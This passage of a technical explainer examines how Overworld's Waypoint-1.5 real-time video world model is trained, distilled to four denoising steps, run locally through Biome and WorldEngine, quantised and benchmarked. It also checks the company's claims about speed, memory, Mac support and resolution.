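where E means the average over the training examples. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce this error, and repeats the process with other clips. (A diagram in the technical report runs the scale the other way, with 1 for a clean frame, and draws the noise levels evenly between 0 and 1. That doesn't match the report's own equations.)

This example follows one number across three frames in which a fern grows brighter as the player walks towards it. The three draws from the bell curve are −1.5, 0.2 and 1.5. These draws, the noise values and the network's estimates are all made up.

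| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value x | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Noise level σ | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Noise ε | −0.40 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Noised value x + σ(ε − x) | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| True velocity ε − x | −1.20 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| Network's estimate | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The loss is the average of the bottom row, about 0.14, and most of it comes from frame 3. That frame is mostly noise, so it gives the network little information about the fern. The network has to rely on frame 1, which is nearly clean, the blurrier frame 2, and the fact that the player is holding W. No frames come before frame 1, so the network has to clean it up using only what is still visible in it.

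Next time, the noise levels might be reversed. Frame 3 would then be nearly clean and frame 1 nearly hidden, so the network would have to rely more on the current frame than on earlier ones. Because the loss covers all the frames, one pass over a clip provides a training example for every frame. Overworld's training clips have 192 latent frames, or 12.8 seconds of play. This is longer than the network's 128-frame context window, so the network trains with a full window during the last third of a full-length clip.

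The squared error also helps explain why one step isn't enough to produce a good frame. If several clean frames are plausible, the estimate with the smallest expected error is their average. When the player opens a door and the new frame is still pure noise, that average is a blur of many possible rooms. Lapp told Machine Learning Street Talk that the safest place for such a model to point is the middle of the data. A small step in that direction reveals some of the frame, which rules out some of the rooms, so the next estimate can be more specific.

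### How well this prepares the network for play

Chen and colleagues tested Diffusion Forcing on videos from Minecraft and from DMLab, a set of simulated 3D mazes. Their model stayed stable for 1,000 frames, well beyond the length of its training clips. Versions of the same network trained with teacher forcing or with equal noise on every frame soon broke down. They compared the versions using sample videos rather than a score. The network was small and recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary of the past instead of attending to stored frames. *History-Guided Video Diffusion* (2025) later applied the method to transformers, the type of network in Waypoint-1.5. Overworld reports no tests of the method against the alternatives.

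Chen and colleagues got part of the stability in their test by having the network treat finished frames as slightly noisy during generation, so that it wouldn't rely too heavily on details that might be wrong. Overworld did something similar with the pretrained model, keeping past frames at a noise level of 0.15.

The training resembles this situation only loosely, although Rajpal and colleagues describe it as "directly mirroring" the situation. Their formula gives only about 4% of training frames a noise level of 0.15 or below, so almost no training clips had a history that was that clean throughout. The network had to generalise from histories with mixed noise levels, in which most frames were far noisier.

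The noise also differs from the network's own mistakes. Random static has no pattern and affects every part of a picture alike, whereas a mistake can be a clean, sharp image of something wrong, such as a tree trunk that has melted into the path. Pretraining doesn't train the network to recover from such mistakes. Rajpal and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained model therefore drifts over long rollouts, a problem that the second stage of training addresses.

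### Sequence packing and the NorMuon optimiser

Recordings don't divide neatly into clips of equal length, but graphics processors work best on batches of a fixed size, so Rajpal and colleagues place clips one after another in the same training sequence. If a sequence has room for 192 latent frames, clips of 100, 60 and 32 frames exactly fill it. Padding each clip separately with empty frames would take three sequences and waste computation, because two-thirds of the space would be empty. Every token carries the number of its clip, and the network can only attend to tokens with the same number. Without this restriction, a forest scene might pick up traces of a racing game earlier in the sequence.

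Overworld also says packing lets the model train on "long effective context windows". But each frame can attend only to frames in its own clip, so packing doesn't lengthen the model's memory. It saves computation, which Overworld can use to train on more footage.

The optimiser is the rule that turns the measured errors into changes to the parameters. The usual choice, Adam, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon still changes some neurons (rows of the matrix) much more than others. Its modified optimiser keeps a running average of the size of each row's updates and uses it to make the sizes more similar across rows.

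Li and colleagues tested NorMuon on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and measured a 22% gain in training efficiency over Adam and 11% over Muon. NorMuon needed about half as much memory as Adam for its running averages, and each step took only about 3% longer. Overworld uses NorMuon for the large matrices in the attention layers and per-token networks, with a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, updates the remaining parameters at a tenth of that rate. Waypoint-1.5 is close in size to the language model in that test, so a similar saving is plausible, but Overworld has published no comparison on video.

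## Cutting the work per frame from 120 network passes to four

After pretraining, Overworld's network could continue a walk along the forest path, but it was too slow to be playable and its scenes degraded over time. Rajpal and colleagues trace these faults to two separate causes.

The slowness comes from taking 60 denoising steps per latent frame. Each step needs two network passes for classifier-free guidance, one with the conditioning and one without. That makes 120 passes per latent frame, or 1,800 for each second of video. Overworld's fastest 720p result on an RTX 5090 works out to about 1.8 milliseconds per pass, so 120 passes would take more than 0.2 seconds, while live play at full speed allows 67 milliseconds per latent frame.

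The scenes degrade because of exposure bias, a mismatch between the past frames the network receives in training and those it receives during play. In pretraining, these frames always came from real footage, even where noise hid part of them, but during play the network generates them, so they include its mistakes. Overworld kept a little noise on past frames to reduce the problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self Forcing* that this kind of remedy makes video less consistent over time and leaves the mismatch in place.

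Overworld's second training stage addresses both problems by turning the pretrained network into a four-step student. It uses Self-Forcing to counter exposure bias and Distribution Matching Distillation to cut the number of steps.

### Practising on its own frames

In Self-Forcing, the student generates whole clips during training just as it would during play. It starts each frame from random noise, removes the noise in a few steps, and stores the finished frame's keys and values in the cache. The training program then evaluates the clip and adjusts the student's parameters. If a tree trunk has blurred by the tenth frame, the student has to generate the eleventh from a history that includes the blur, and the program corrects how it handles that history.

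To work out how each parameter contributed to an error, the program has to keep the intermediate results of every calculation that led to it. Keeping them for all four steps of every frame would take too much memory, so Huang and colleagues keep them for only one step per frame. For each clip, they draw a random number from one to four, stop the denoising of every frame after that many steps, and train on the last step they ran. Over many clips, this trains the model on all four steps.

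They also treat the cached history as fixed. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out that the student therefore learns from each chunk of video only through that chunk's own calculations. Suppose a small flaw in frame 10 has grown into a melted trunk by frame 40. The program can correct how the student handles frame 40, but it can't trace the error back through the cache to frame 10. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcuts may limit what a model learns about long-range connections.

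Their experiments are still good evidence for the method. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, about the same size as Waypoint-1.5. The scores below are out of 100 and come from VBench, an automated benchmark of video quality and fit to a text prompt. In all five rows, the model generates one latent frame at a time, as Waypoint-1.5 does.

| Training method | Denoising steps | VBench score |
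|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing | 50 | 77.24 |
| Teacher forcing | 50 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion Forcing, then distillation | 4 | 80.56 |
| Teacher forcing, then distillation | 4 | 78.12 |
| Self-Forcing with distillation | 4 | 84.26 |

All three four-step models used the same distillation method, so the gap of nearly four points between the third row and the last comes from training on self-generated history. The model in the last row scores the same as the original Wan2.1, which denoises a whole clip at once and is far slower.

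These numbers are hard to apply to Waypoint-1.5 for two reasons. The clips were only five seconds long, and no player controlled them. The distilled runs also used a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan as the teacher, whereas Overworld's teacher is a frozen copy of its own 1.28-billion-parameter network. The larger teacher may not matter much, since a run with a teacher the same size as its student and a related training loss reached 83.54.

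Rajpal and colleagues write that Self-Forcing "directly eliminates" the mismatch that causes drift. That is a fair description for rollouts of the same length as those in training, but Rajpal and colleagues don't give the training length, and Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in videos much longer than their training clips. Drift also has other causes. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites earlier findings that colours shift and pictures blur even in models trained without the mismatch.

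### Student, teacher and critic

Self-Forcing leaves open how the program should evaluate a clip the student has made up. Pretraining compared each prediction with a real frame, but a rollout soon departs from any recording, so there is no correct frame to compare it with. Distribution Matching Distillation instead compares the kinds of frames the student produces with the kinds its teacher would produce. It uses three networks:

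- The teacher is the pretrained model. It stays frozen throughout.
- The critic trains continuously on the student's output. It learns to remove noise from the student's frames, with the same kind of squared error as in pretraining, so it becomes a model of what the student currently generates.
- The student generates frames in four steps. The program adjusts it until teacher and critic agree about its frames.

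For each update, the program takes a frame x̂ from the student, adds noise to it, and asks the teacher and the critic for their estimates of the clean frame. It then moves the student's output towards a target:

target = x̂ + (teacher's estimate − critic's estimate)

Suppose one number in the student's frame is 0.70. The teacher estimates 0.82 from the noised frame, and the critic estimates 0.74. The difference is 0.08, so the target is 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78. (The numbers are made up, and the published method also scales the difference according to the noise level.) Both estimates are above 0.70 partly because the networks are working from a noisy frame. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the teacher's removes that part of the shift and leaves the difference between the worlds the teacher and the student generate.

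*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for still images and illustrated how, without a critic, the student's samples all collapse onto the nearest very likely result. Subtracting the critic's estimate spreads the samples out again by steering the student away from whatever it already produces too often.

Mathematically, the updates reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher:

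KL(student ‖ teacher) = E[log p_student(x) − log p_teacher(x)], with x drawn from the student

Nobody can compute the probability of a particular frame under either network, but the program needs only the direction in which this quantity falls, and the two noise-removing networks provide that direction.

The 2023 version produced an image in one step, but it needed a second loss that compared the student's images with finished images the teacher had made from the same noise. In *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) estimated that preparing those pairs for one large image model would take about 700 days on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They dropped the second loss and extended the method to four steps. They also trained the student on its own partly denoised images instead of noised real ones. Self-Forcing applies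 much the same idea along a video instead of within one picture. Overworld cites this 2024 version of the method.

### A weight of 15 on the controls

The student doesn't learn to match the teacher's plain prediction. It learns to match a version that exaggerates the effect of the player's input, according to the formula

v = v∅ + 15(v_ctrl − v∅) + 2(v_ctx − v∅)

Each v is a velocity estimate, as in pretraining. The network makes v∅ without conditioning, v_ctrl with the controls and v_ctx with the context of past frames. Each bracket therefore isolates the effect of one kind of information, and the weights multiply that effect. (Whether v_ctrl also takes past frames into account is unclear from the technical report.)

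This example follows a single number in the frame when the player moves the mouse to the right. The predictions are invented.

| | Weights of 1 and 1 | Weights of 15 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned prediction v∅ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effect of controls (v_ctrl = 0.23) | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Effect of context (v_ctx = 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Result v | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The mouse accounts for more than two-thirds of the adjustment with Overworld's weights, compared with less than a quarter with equal weights. Overworld's weights also amplify errors. If v_ctrl were 0.25 instead of 0.23, the result would rise by 0.30, nearly as much as the whole prediction in the first column. Rearranging the formula gives v = 15v_ctrl + 2v_ctx − 16v∅, so an error of the same size in the unconditioned prediction would change the result slightly more.

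Huang and colleagues used a weight of 3, but they were strengthening the effect of a text prompt, so the two numbers aren't on the same scale. Overworld's weight may be high because the raw effect of the controls is small whenever the past frames already show what the player is doing. Rajpal and colleagues don't explain how they chose 15 or report results for other values.

Once the student has learned the exaggerated version, it can produce that version in a single pass. Training also fixes the guidance weight in the student, so a developer who finds the downloaded model too sluggish or too jumpy can't simply turn guidance up or down, as they could with the pretrained model.

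High guidance may also compensate for a weakness of the distillation method. According to Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), Distribution Matching Distillation does not directly train the student to follow the camera controls, so its view can drift from the movement the user asked for. They added a separate training signal for camera movement in *Wonder*, a real-time world model from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University. Overworld's student gets only an indirect signal, through a teacher that weights the controls fifteenfold.

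### Keeping the critic close

The method works only if the critic keeps up with the student, which changes after every update. When Yin and colleagues first removed the second loss in 2024, the average brightness of the student's images kept swinging up and down. They attributed this to the critic lagging behind, so they updated it five times for every update of the student.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SenseFlow*, found that this wasn't enough for image models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Overworld adopted two of their additions. The first, implicit distribution alignment, moves the critic's parameters ψ slightly towards the student's parameters θ after each student update:

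ψ ← λψ + (1 − λ)θ

λ is just below 1. If it were 0.99, each critic parameter would move one hundredth of the way toward the corresponding student parameter. This is possible because both networks have the same layout.

The second addition, intra-segment guidance, uses the noise levels that a four-step student skips. Suppose the student must go from a noise level of 0.75 to 0.3 in one step. During training, the teacher takes the frame from 0.75 to a level in between, say 0.5, and the student continues from there to 0.3. The program then trains the student to reach the same result in a single step from 0.75.

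Ge and colleagues needed only the first addition for the 8-billion-parameter model, but both for the larger one. They also report that the older remedy, updating the critic more often, works for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. By that measure, Waypoint-1.5 is small enough to train without either addition. Video rollouts may well be harder to stabilise than single images, but Overworld hasn't published a training run without the additions to show whether Waypoint-1.5 needs them.

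### Training many frames in one pass

A rollout has to generate frames one at a time, because each frame depends on the one before. Calculating the parameter changes separately for every frame would add a second slow, frame-by-frame process. Overworld avoids this by packing all the frames into one sequence for this calculation.

For a rollout of three frames, the program puts two copies of each frame into the sequence, a clean one that serves as history and a current one on which the student trains. An attention mask, which determines which tokens can use which others, then recreates the conditions of play. The current copy of frame 3 can attend to itself and to the clean copies of frames 1 and 2, but not to the clean copy of frame 3, which would reveal the answer. The clean copies attend only to one another. One pass through this sequence, which is twice as long as the original, yields corrections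 for all three frames.

(The technical report's wording is stricter. It restricts current frames to "their own same-frame tokens", which would cut them off from the history altogether and make the ban on their clean copies unnecessary. The restriction presumably applies only among the current copies.)

Rajpal and colleagues call this technique "sequence-packed teacher forcing". The name is a little confusing because teacher forcing normally means training on real past frames, but here the student generates them. Rajpal and colleagues credit *Solaris* (2026), a multiplayer world model for Minecraft, with developing the same packing independently.

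### Four steps, and where the factor of 30 comes from

The finished student starts each latent frame at a noise level of 1.0 and takes it to 0.9, 0.75, 0.3 and then 0.0. The first two steps together remove 25% of the noise, the third removes 45% and the last removes 30%. The student therefore takes its two smallest steps first, while the frame is still mostly noise and the layout of the scene is not yet settled.

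Most of this schedule follows from a setting of the pretrained model called a shift, with a value of 3. The usual formula for it, which Huang and colleagues use with a value of 5, is

σ′ = 3σ / (1 + 2σ)

The shift formula turns the evenly spaced noise levels 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 into 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Overworld's schedule is the same except that it has 0.3 in place of 0.5. The formula concentrates the steps at high noise levels, with half of the pretrained model's 60 steps above 0.75. This contradicts the technical report's explanation that the shift concentrates them at low noise levels.

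Overworld's claim of a roughly 30-fold speed-up comes from counting passes. Building the guidance into the student halves the count from 120 to 60, and taking four steps instead of 60 divides it by 15:

120 / 4 = 2 × 15 = 30

Other ways of counting give different factors.

| What the count includes | Pretrained model | Student | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising passes, as Overworld counts them | 120 | 4 | 30-fold |
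| The same, plus one pass to fill the cache | 121 | 5 | 24-fold |
| Denoising passes, with the teacher's three-part guidance | 180 | 4 | 45-fold |

The middle row is closest to what a player would notice, because the program has to fill the cache before it can start the next frame. The last row reflects an inconsistency in the technical report, where the guidance formula needs three predictions but the count of 120 allows for only two. Overworld probably ran the pretrained model with a simpler form of guidance than it used for the teacher. Rajpal and colleagues call the factor of 30 a "total inference speedup", but they publish no timing of the pretrained model. The overall gain would be somewhat smaller, because decoding the pictures takes the same time for both models.

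Going below four steps would reduce the work further, but it lowers video quality. In *Data-Forcing Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two steps with a 2-billion-parameter video model. Fast-moving hands blurred, faces lost detail, and some videos hardly moved.

### What the student may have lost

Rajpal and colleagues measure only speed. They don't compare the 60-step and four-step models using the same seed images and key presses, so nobody outside the company knows how much the shortcut reduced quality. They also report no ablations, tests that remove one ingredient at a time, which would show whether Self-Forcing, the two additions from *SenseFlow* or the weight of 15 made a difference. Their introduction mentions FVD, a common measure of how closely generated clips resemble real ones, but they give no score. Their evidence that the four-step model makes high-quality,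 stable video is a few example rollouts shown as still frames.

Research on other models suggests that distillation can reduce variety without lowering average picture quality. Chen, Liu and colleagues distilled the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 to four steps with the 2024 version of the method and generated eight videos for each of 140 prompts. The average of the VBench quality scores hardly changed, at 0.901 for the student and 0.899 for the teacher. But the student's eight videos for a prompt were much more alike than the teacher's. One measure of visual variety fell from 0.301 to 0.190, and the average distance between the cameras' final positions fell from 30.6 to 9.1. The student's colours were also visibly too strong.

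The cause is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the teacher would put a kitchen behind a certain door 60% of the time, a corridor 30% and a garden 10%. *CoDMD* (2026) proves that a student that always generates one of these has a divergence of −log π, where π is the teacher's probability for that result. Always generating kitchens gives 0.51, corridors 1.20 and gardens 2.30, so the kitchen is the best single choice. A student that generated all three in the right proportions would have a divergence of zero. But training evaluates only what the student generates, so if it never generates a garden, no update moves it towards one. *VDOT++* (2026) adds that the problem is worst early in training, when the student's output has little in common with the teacher's.

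Earlier versions of the method had some protection against this. In a small demonstration in the 2023 paper by Yin and colleagues, the student missed one of two groups of results until they added the loss based on the teacher's finished images. The 2024 version replaced that loss with a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Overworld's description of its training includes neither the loss nor the second network.

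It is unclear how much this matters for Waypoint-1.5. Because the player steers the camera, the loss of camera variety that Chen, Liu and colleagues measured should matter less than in a model that determines the camera view itself. The risk is greater where the network has to generate new content, such as the room behind a door or the scenery that appears when the player turns around. Xu and colleagues found reduced variety in their own distilled world model, so they trained different students for different denoising steps.

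Chen, Liu and colleagues tried a repair that takes less compute. In about half of the updates, they gave the teacher a real video in place of the student's. After 100 to 300 such training steps, the camera distance had recovered to 18.5, but visual variety had risen only from 0.190 to 0.205. They also tried the repair on a model trained with Self-Forcing, which had let crab-like figures gradually emerge from a scene of stones and the carriages of a train separate. The scenes held together better after the repair, though they showed this only in example videos. Overworld has more than 100,000 hours of real footage that it could use in the same way.

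## The software that runs it and the computers it supports

The distilled network is a large file of numbers, so a player needs other software to walk around in the worlds it generates. Overworld splits this work between two programs. Biome opens a window, reads the keyboard and mouse, and displays the pictures, while WorldEngine runs the network. Overworld describes WorldEngine as a library that doesn't draw on the screen or read input devices, so Biome or another developer's program has to do both.

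### From double-click to first picture

On Windows, the player installs Biome like any other program. The first launch needs an internet connection because Biome still has to download the model and the code that runs it.

Downloading and installing that code took a little over seven minutes on mesutmamuk's Windows PC, according to a log mesutmamuk posted in *Overworld* (2026). The log is from Pinokio, a tool that automates the installation of AI programs and sets up Biome's server without Biome's window. Pinokio installed 75 software packages, including WorldEngine, the TAEHV autoencoder, a library of fast low-precision routines, and a version of PyTorch (the standard toolkit for neural networks) built for Nvidia cards.

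Some of the other packages are tools for building a small web server. WorldEngine runs inside this server on the player's own PC, and Biome connects to it as a browser connects to a website. The server can also run on a different computer, so someone with a thin laptop can use a desktop PC for the heavy computation. Overworld's *Biome* page on GitHub links to instructions for this setup.

The server downloads the weights from Hugging Face, loads them into the graphics card's memory and compiles the network, which can take several minutes the first time. It then encodes the seed image and runs the network on it once to fill the key-value cache.

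Now the player can move. Biome sends the state of the keys and mouse to the server, and WorldEngine generates one latent frame, decodes it into four pictures and adds it to the history. Biome shows the four pictures at even intervals while the server works on the next latent frame. (Rajpal and colleagues write that latent frames after the first come "in groups of 4", but they also describe generating one at a time. They probably mean groups of four displayed frames.)

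Biome and the server have to keep pace with each other. A fast card can finish pictures sooner than Biome needs them, and if the surplus waits in a queue, the player sees the effect of a key press later. At 60 frames a second, every group of four waiting pictures adds 67 milliseconds of delay. In April, Overworld fixed a related fault in which the timing of the pictures drifted if the server got too far ahead, according to its *v1.1.0-rc2* release notes.

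### Why the first start is slow

PyTorch normally runs a network one operation at a time. The processor sends the graphics card a separate instruction for each operation, such as multiplying two matrices or adding a vector, and each instruction takes a little time to issue. At full speed, Waypoint-1.5 makes 75 passes a second through 24 blocks. Even at ten operations per block, that would be 18,000 instructions a second, and the card could spend much of its time idle between instructions.

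WorldEngine avoids this by using PyTorch to compile the network into a fixed program for the graphics card before play begins. The compiler merges neighbouring operations, so the card doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. It also tries several ways of doing the heaviest calculations and keeps the fastest. It then records the sequence of operations, so the processor can start a whole series with one command.

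Rajpal and colleagues compile two of these programs. One handles the denoising steps, during which the stored history doesn't change, and the other handles the extra pass that adds a finished frame to the cache. Both work only with data of a fixed size, which the ring buffer provides because its size never changes. If the cache grew during play, PyTorch would have to recompile the programs or use slower ones that can handle different sizes.

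Overworld calls this ahead-of-time compilation, but it happens on the player's computer. The fastest version of a calculation on an RTX 3090 may not be the fastest on an RTX 5090, so a single version compiled by Overworld would run slower than it could on some cards.

The developer cocktailpeanut warns users of a Pinokio launcher for Biome's server, in *Overworld Low VRAM Word Model Simulator*, that the first load takes a while. After that, choosing another image brings up a new world instantly. This makes sense because a new seed image changes the numbers in the cache but not its size. Switching from 360p to 720p does change the size, so it would need a new compilation.

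Compilation can also fail. mesutmamuk's installation ended with the error "PassManager::run failed", which most likely came from the compiler rather than a lack of memory. The computer had an RTX 2080 graphics card, one generation older than the oldest cards Overworld supports.

### Eight bits instead of sixteen

Overworld distributes the weights in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. WorldEngine can convert them to INT8, which stores each weight as a whole number from about −127 to 127. A group of weights shares a scale, and the program multiplies the whole numbers by this scale to recover the approximate original weights.

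Suppose the scale is 0.005 and one of the weights is 0.123. Dividing gives 24.6, which rounds to 25, so the stored weight stands for 0.125. (The numbers in this example are made up.)

The name w8a8 on the model card means that the activations, the numbers passing through the network, also have 8 bits. The graphics card can then multiply whole numbers and apply the scales at the end:

output ≈ s_w · s_a · Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

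Here wᵢ and aᵢ are the rounded weights and activations, and s_w and s_a are their scales. An activation of 1.38 with a scale of 0.02 becomes 69. The card multiplies 25 by 69 to get 1,725, and multiplying that by the two scales gives 0.1725. The product of the original numbers is about 0.1697. Each output is the sum of thousands of such products, and some of the rounding errors cancel out.

INT8 halves the memory needed for the weights, and graphics cards multiply 8-bit whole numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Rajpal and colleagues report a consistent speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, although the gains in their table range from 1.1 to 2.2 times. They don't compare the picture quality of the two formats. Rounding could matter more here than in an image generator because every finished frame becomes part of the history used to generate later ones. Nobody has published a test of whether worlds drift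 sooner in INT8.

WorldEngine has also offered smaller formats. *Waypoint 1 Small*, Overworld's model card for the previous model, lists a 4-bit format for Nvidia's newest generation of graphics cards among the options. Overworld's published measurements of Waypoint-1.5 cover only BF16 and INT8.

### How much memory it needs

Biome's GitHub page lists an Nvidia card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory as a requirement. Based on the published configuration, the network's 1.28 billion weights should take up only 2.56 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Each latent frame adds 2 MiB (about 2.1 megabytes) of keys and values per layer at 720p, and a quarter of that at 360p.

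The table adds these up in gigabytes, assuming INT8 applies to all the weights and the cache stays at 16 bits. The third row is the extra space the published code reserves in the long-range layers but doesn't use. The last row gives the results that Rajpal and colleagues report for an RTX 3070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory.

| | 720p BF16 | 720p INT8 | 360p BF16 | 360p INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
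| Weights | 2.56 | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Cache in use | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Cache reserved but unused | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| On an 8 GB RTX 3070 | Out of memory | Ran | Out of memory | Ran |

Rajpal and colleagues say the 720p failure happened because 8 gigabytes can't hold both the BF16 weights and the cache. By this estimate, they fit with more than 3 gigabytes to spare. The 360p failure is even harder to explain this way, because that version needs less memory for weights and cache than the 720p INT8 version, which ran on the same card.

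The weights may take up more space than the official count of 1.28 billion parameters implies. Hugging Face's automatic count on Overworld's page for the 720p model is 2 billion. One possible reason is that the file holds a separate copy of the shared scale, bias and gate layer for each of the 24 blocks, which would bring the count to 1.86 billion. If the program also keeps these copies separate in memory, the 720p BF16 total rises to about 6 gigabytes, which is still less than the card has.

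Something else must therefore use a lot of memory in BF16 mode. Compilation is a plausible cause, because the compiler needs memory to try out different versions of a calculation. Nvidia's software, the picture decoder and the Windows desktop also use some. The results passed between layers are too small to explain the usage, since the largest set for one 720p latent frame takes only about 8 megabytes. Rajpal and colleagues publish no breakdown, so the cause remains a guess.

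In their other tests, the RTX 3060 ran every combination. Its standard version has 12 gigabytes of memory, so BF16 probably needs between 8 and 12. INT8 fits in 8 at both resolutions. cocktailpeanut's launcher, which also targets 8-gigabyte cards, starts with the 360p INT8 version and suggests the larger models to people with 12 to 16 gigabytes.

Biome's 16-gigabyte requirement is therefore better read as a comfortable margin than as a hard limit. A hard limit would conflict with Overworld's claim to support desktop cards from the RTX 30 series onwards, because only the RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti in that series have 16 gigabytes or more. It would also seem inconsistent with Overworld's statement, in the next sentence on the same page, that most cards from the last five years will run the model.

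### Windows and Linux, but no Mac version at launch

Overworld announced Mac support in its press release, but this was wrong for the software that runs on the player's own computer. In its launch posts the same day, Overworld promised a Mac version of that software for later. Biome's GitHub page listed Windows and Linux at the end of April, and still did on 3 May. The release notes up to 24 April describe a Windows installer and a Linux package, but no Mac version.

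GamesBeat repeated the mistaken claim of Mac support. The Decoder reported that the software now ran on Mac for the first time, but also said that support for Apple's chips would come "eventually". These statements can't both be true of the local version, because the only Macs without Apple's chips are older models with Intel processors, and Nvidia never released Mac drivers for its RTX cards.

On a charitable reading, the press release also counted Overworld.stream, which runs in a browser and so works on a Mac. That was how Mac owners could play at launch. The model runs on Overworld's servers, so the player's computer only has to send the controls and show the pictures. Overworld also recommends the service to PC owners whose graphics cards are too weak. It needs no setup, but it requires an internet connection and doesn't offer the freedom to "hack and develop stuff" that Matiana, speaking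 to GamesBeat, praised in local models.

There is little sign that this has changed since. In late June, Overworld's card for the 360p model still described support for Apple's chips as coming "soon." In November, cocktailpeanut's launcher was still labeled "NVIDIA GPU REQUIRED," though this is weaker evidence because an outside developer might not have kept up with a new Mac version. The browser remains the only documented way for a Mac owner to play. Running the server on a separate PC with an Nvidia card doesn't solve the problem, since Overworld lists no Mac version of the Biome window that would connect to it.

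Since at least March, Overworld has said that WorldEngine has optimised versions for Nvidia, AMD and Apple hardware. But the installation instructions in its *Quickstart* use a PyTorch version for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on its graphics cards. The server in mesutmamuk's log also uses CUDA. A fast Mac version would need replacements for the parts that depend on CUDA, including the recorded sequences of operations and probably the INT8 routines.

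### Scenes from text, recording and offline play

Overworld published two test versions of Biome 1.1 on 24 April. The main addition lets players create a scene by describing it, whereas Biome 1.0 had only an experimental tool for editing the scenes that came with it. Waypoint-1.5 doesn't accept text, so other models turn the description into a starting picture. Overworld mentions Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as part of this process in the release notes. These models need their own graphics memory, and the feature is off by default. Biome saves the starting picture but not the world the player explored from it, so players who return to a scene start again from the same picture.

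The test versions can also record every session to disk, storing the model's name and scene details in the video file. A new offline mode lets Biome run without contacting the internet once the player has downloaded the model and code. This brings Biome closer to Overworld's aim of worlds that people run on their own machines.

Players can also use a gamepad. Waypoint-1.5 was trained on keyboard and mouse input, so Biome translates the gamepad's buttons into keys the model accepts. The directional pad, for example, maps to W, A, S and D.

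### Open weights, and software with conditions

The weights use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company keep its changes to them secret. Biome and WorldEngine use the GNU General Public License, or GPL. Anyone may use and change GPL software, but someone who distributes a modified version must provide its source code under the same licence.

A studio that built WorldEngine into a game and sold copies would therefore probably have to publish the source code of the combined program. It could avoid this by writing its own software to run the weights. The model card already includes sample code that uses Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models, instead of WorldEngine.

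The GPL requires people to share source code only when they distribute copies of the software. It therefore doesn't ensure that all changes to the inference software, including any that affect safety, "remain open", as Rajpal and colleagues argue it does. A company could remove a safeguard from WorldEngine, run the result on its own servers and let the public play through a browser without publishing the modified code. A related licence, the Affero GPL, covers that case by requiring the operator of a modified program to offer its source code to people who use it over a network.

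## What 720p at 60 frames per second means in measurements

Overworld's headline claim is that Waypoint-1.5 runs at 720p and 60 frames per second. The company has published enough numbers to check both the resolution and the speed, although the unit of its speed figures is doubtful.

### A 720p picture with 512 lines

In video, 720p normally means a picture 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. The 720p version of Waypoint-1.5 generates pictures 1,024 wide and 512 high, which have 57% as many pixels:

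(1,024 × 512) / (1,280 × 720) = 524,288 / 921,600 ≈ 0.57

The 360p version falls short by the same proportion. Standard 360p is 640 by 360, or 230,400 pixels, but the network generates 512 by 256, or 131,072.

The generated picture is also proportionally wider than a standard one, with a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 16 to 9. *Waypoint-1.5 Support* (lapp0, 2026), a proposed change to WorldEngine's code, lists a setting that enforces 720p or 360p for input and output pictures and is on by default. WorldEngine therefore presumably stretches each generated picture by 25% in width and 41% in height, which gives the player a full 720p picture but adds no detail.

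Conventional games also enlarge their pictures. *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* describes DLSS, in which a game draws its frames at a lower resolution and a neural network enlarges them. So "720p" is a fair label for what appears on the screen, but not for what Waypoint-1.5 generates.

Generating the missing pixels would take much more computation. Each token covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and 720 isn't a multiple of 32. The nearest height that fits is 704, the height used in *ABot-World-0* (2026), another world model that runs on a single gaming card. At 1,280 by 704, Waypoint-1.5 would need 880 tokens per latent frame instead of 512. Most of the computation would grow by 72%, and attention would take almost three times as much if the context window stayed the same. Rajpal and colleagues also align the tokens with the fixed blocks in which their attention code works, and 512,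 as a power of two, divides evenly into such blocks.

### Two sets of frame rates

Overworld's model card lists three speeds for the 720p version. Rajpal and colleagues later published a larger set for ten graphics cards. This table shows where the two sets overlap, with the first Waypoint for comparison.

| | Waypoint-1 at 360p, model card | Waypoint-1.5 at 720p, model card | Waypoint-1.5 at 720p, technical report |
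|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, BF16 | 20 | 56 | 66.3 |
| RTX 5090, INT8 | – | 72 | 111.4 |
| RTX 3090, INT8 | – | 30 | 37.4 |

The figure of 20 frames per second for Waypoint-1 is at the low end of Overworld's earlier estimate. The Waypoint-1 model card listed 20 to 30 on an RTX 5090 and about 35 on the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a professional graphics card.

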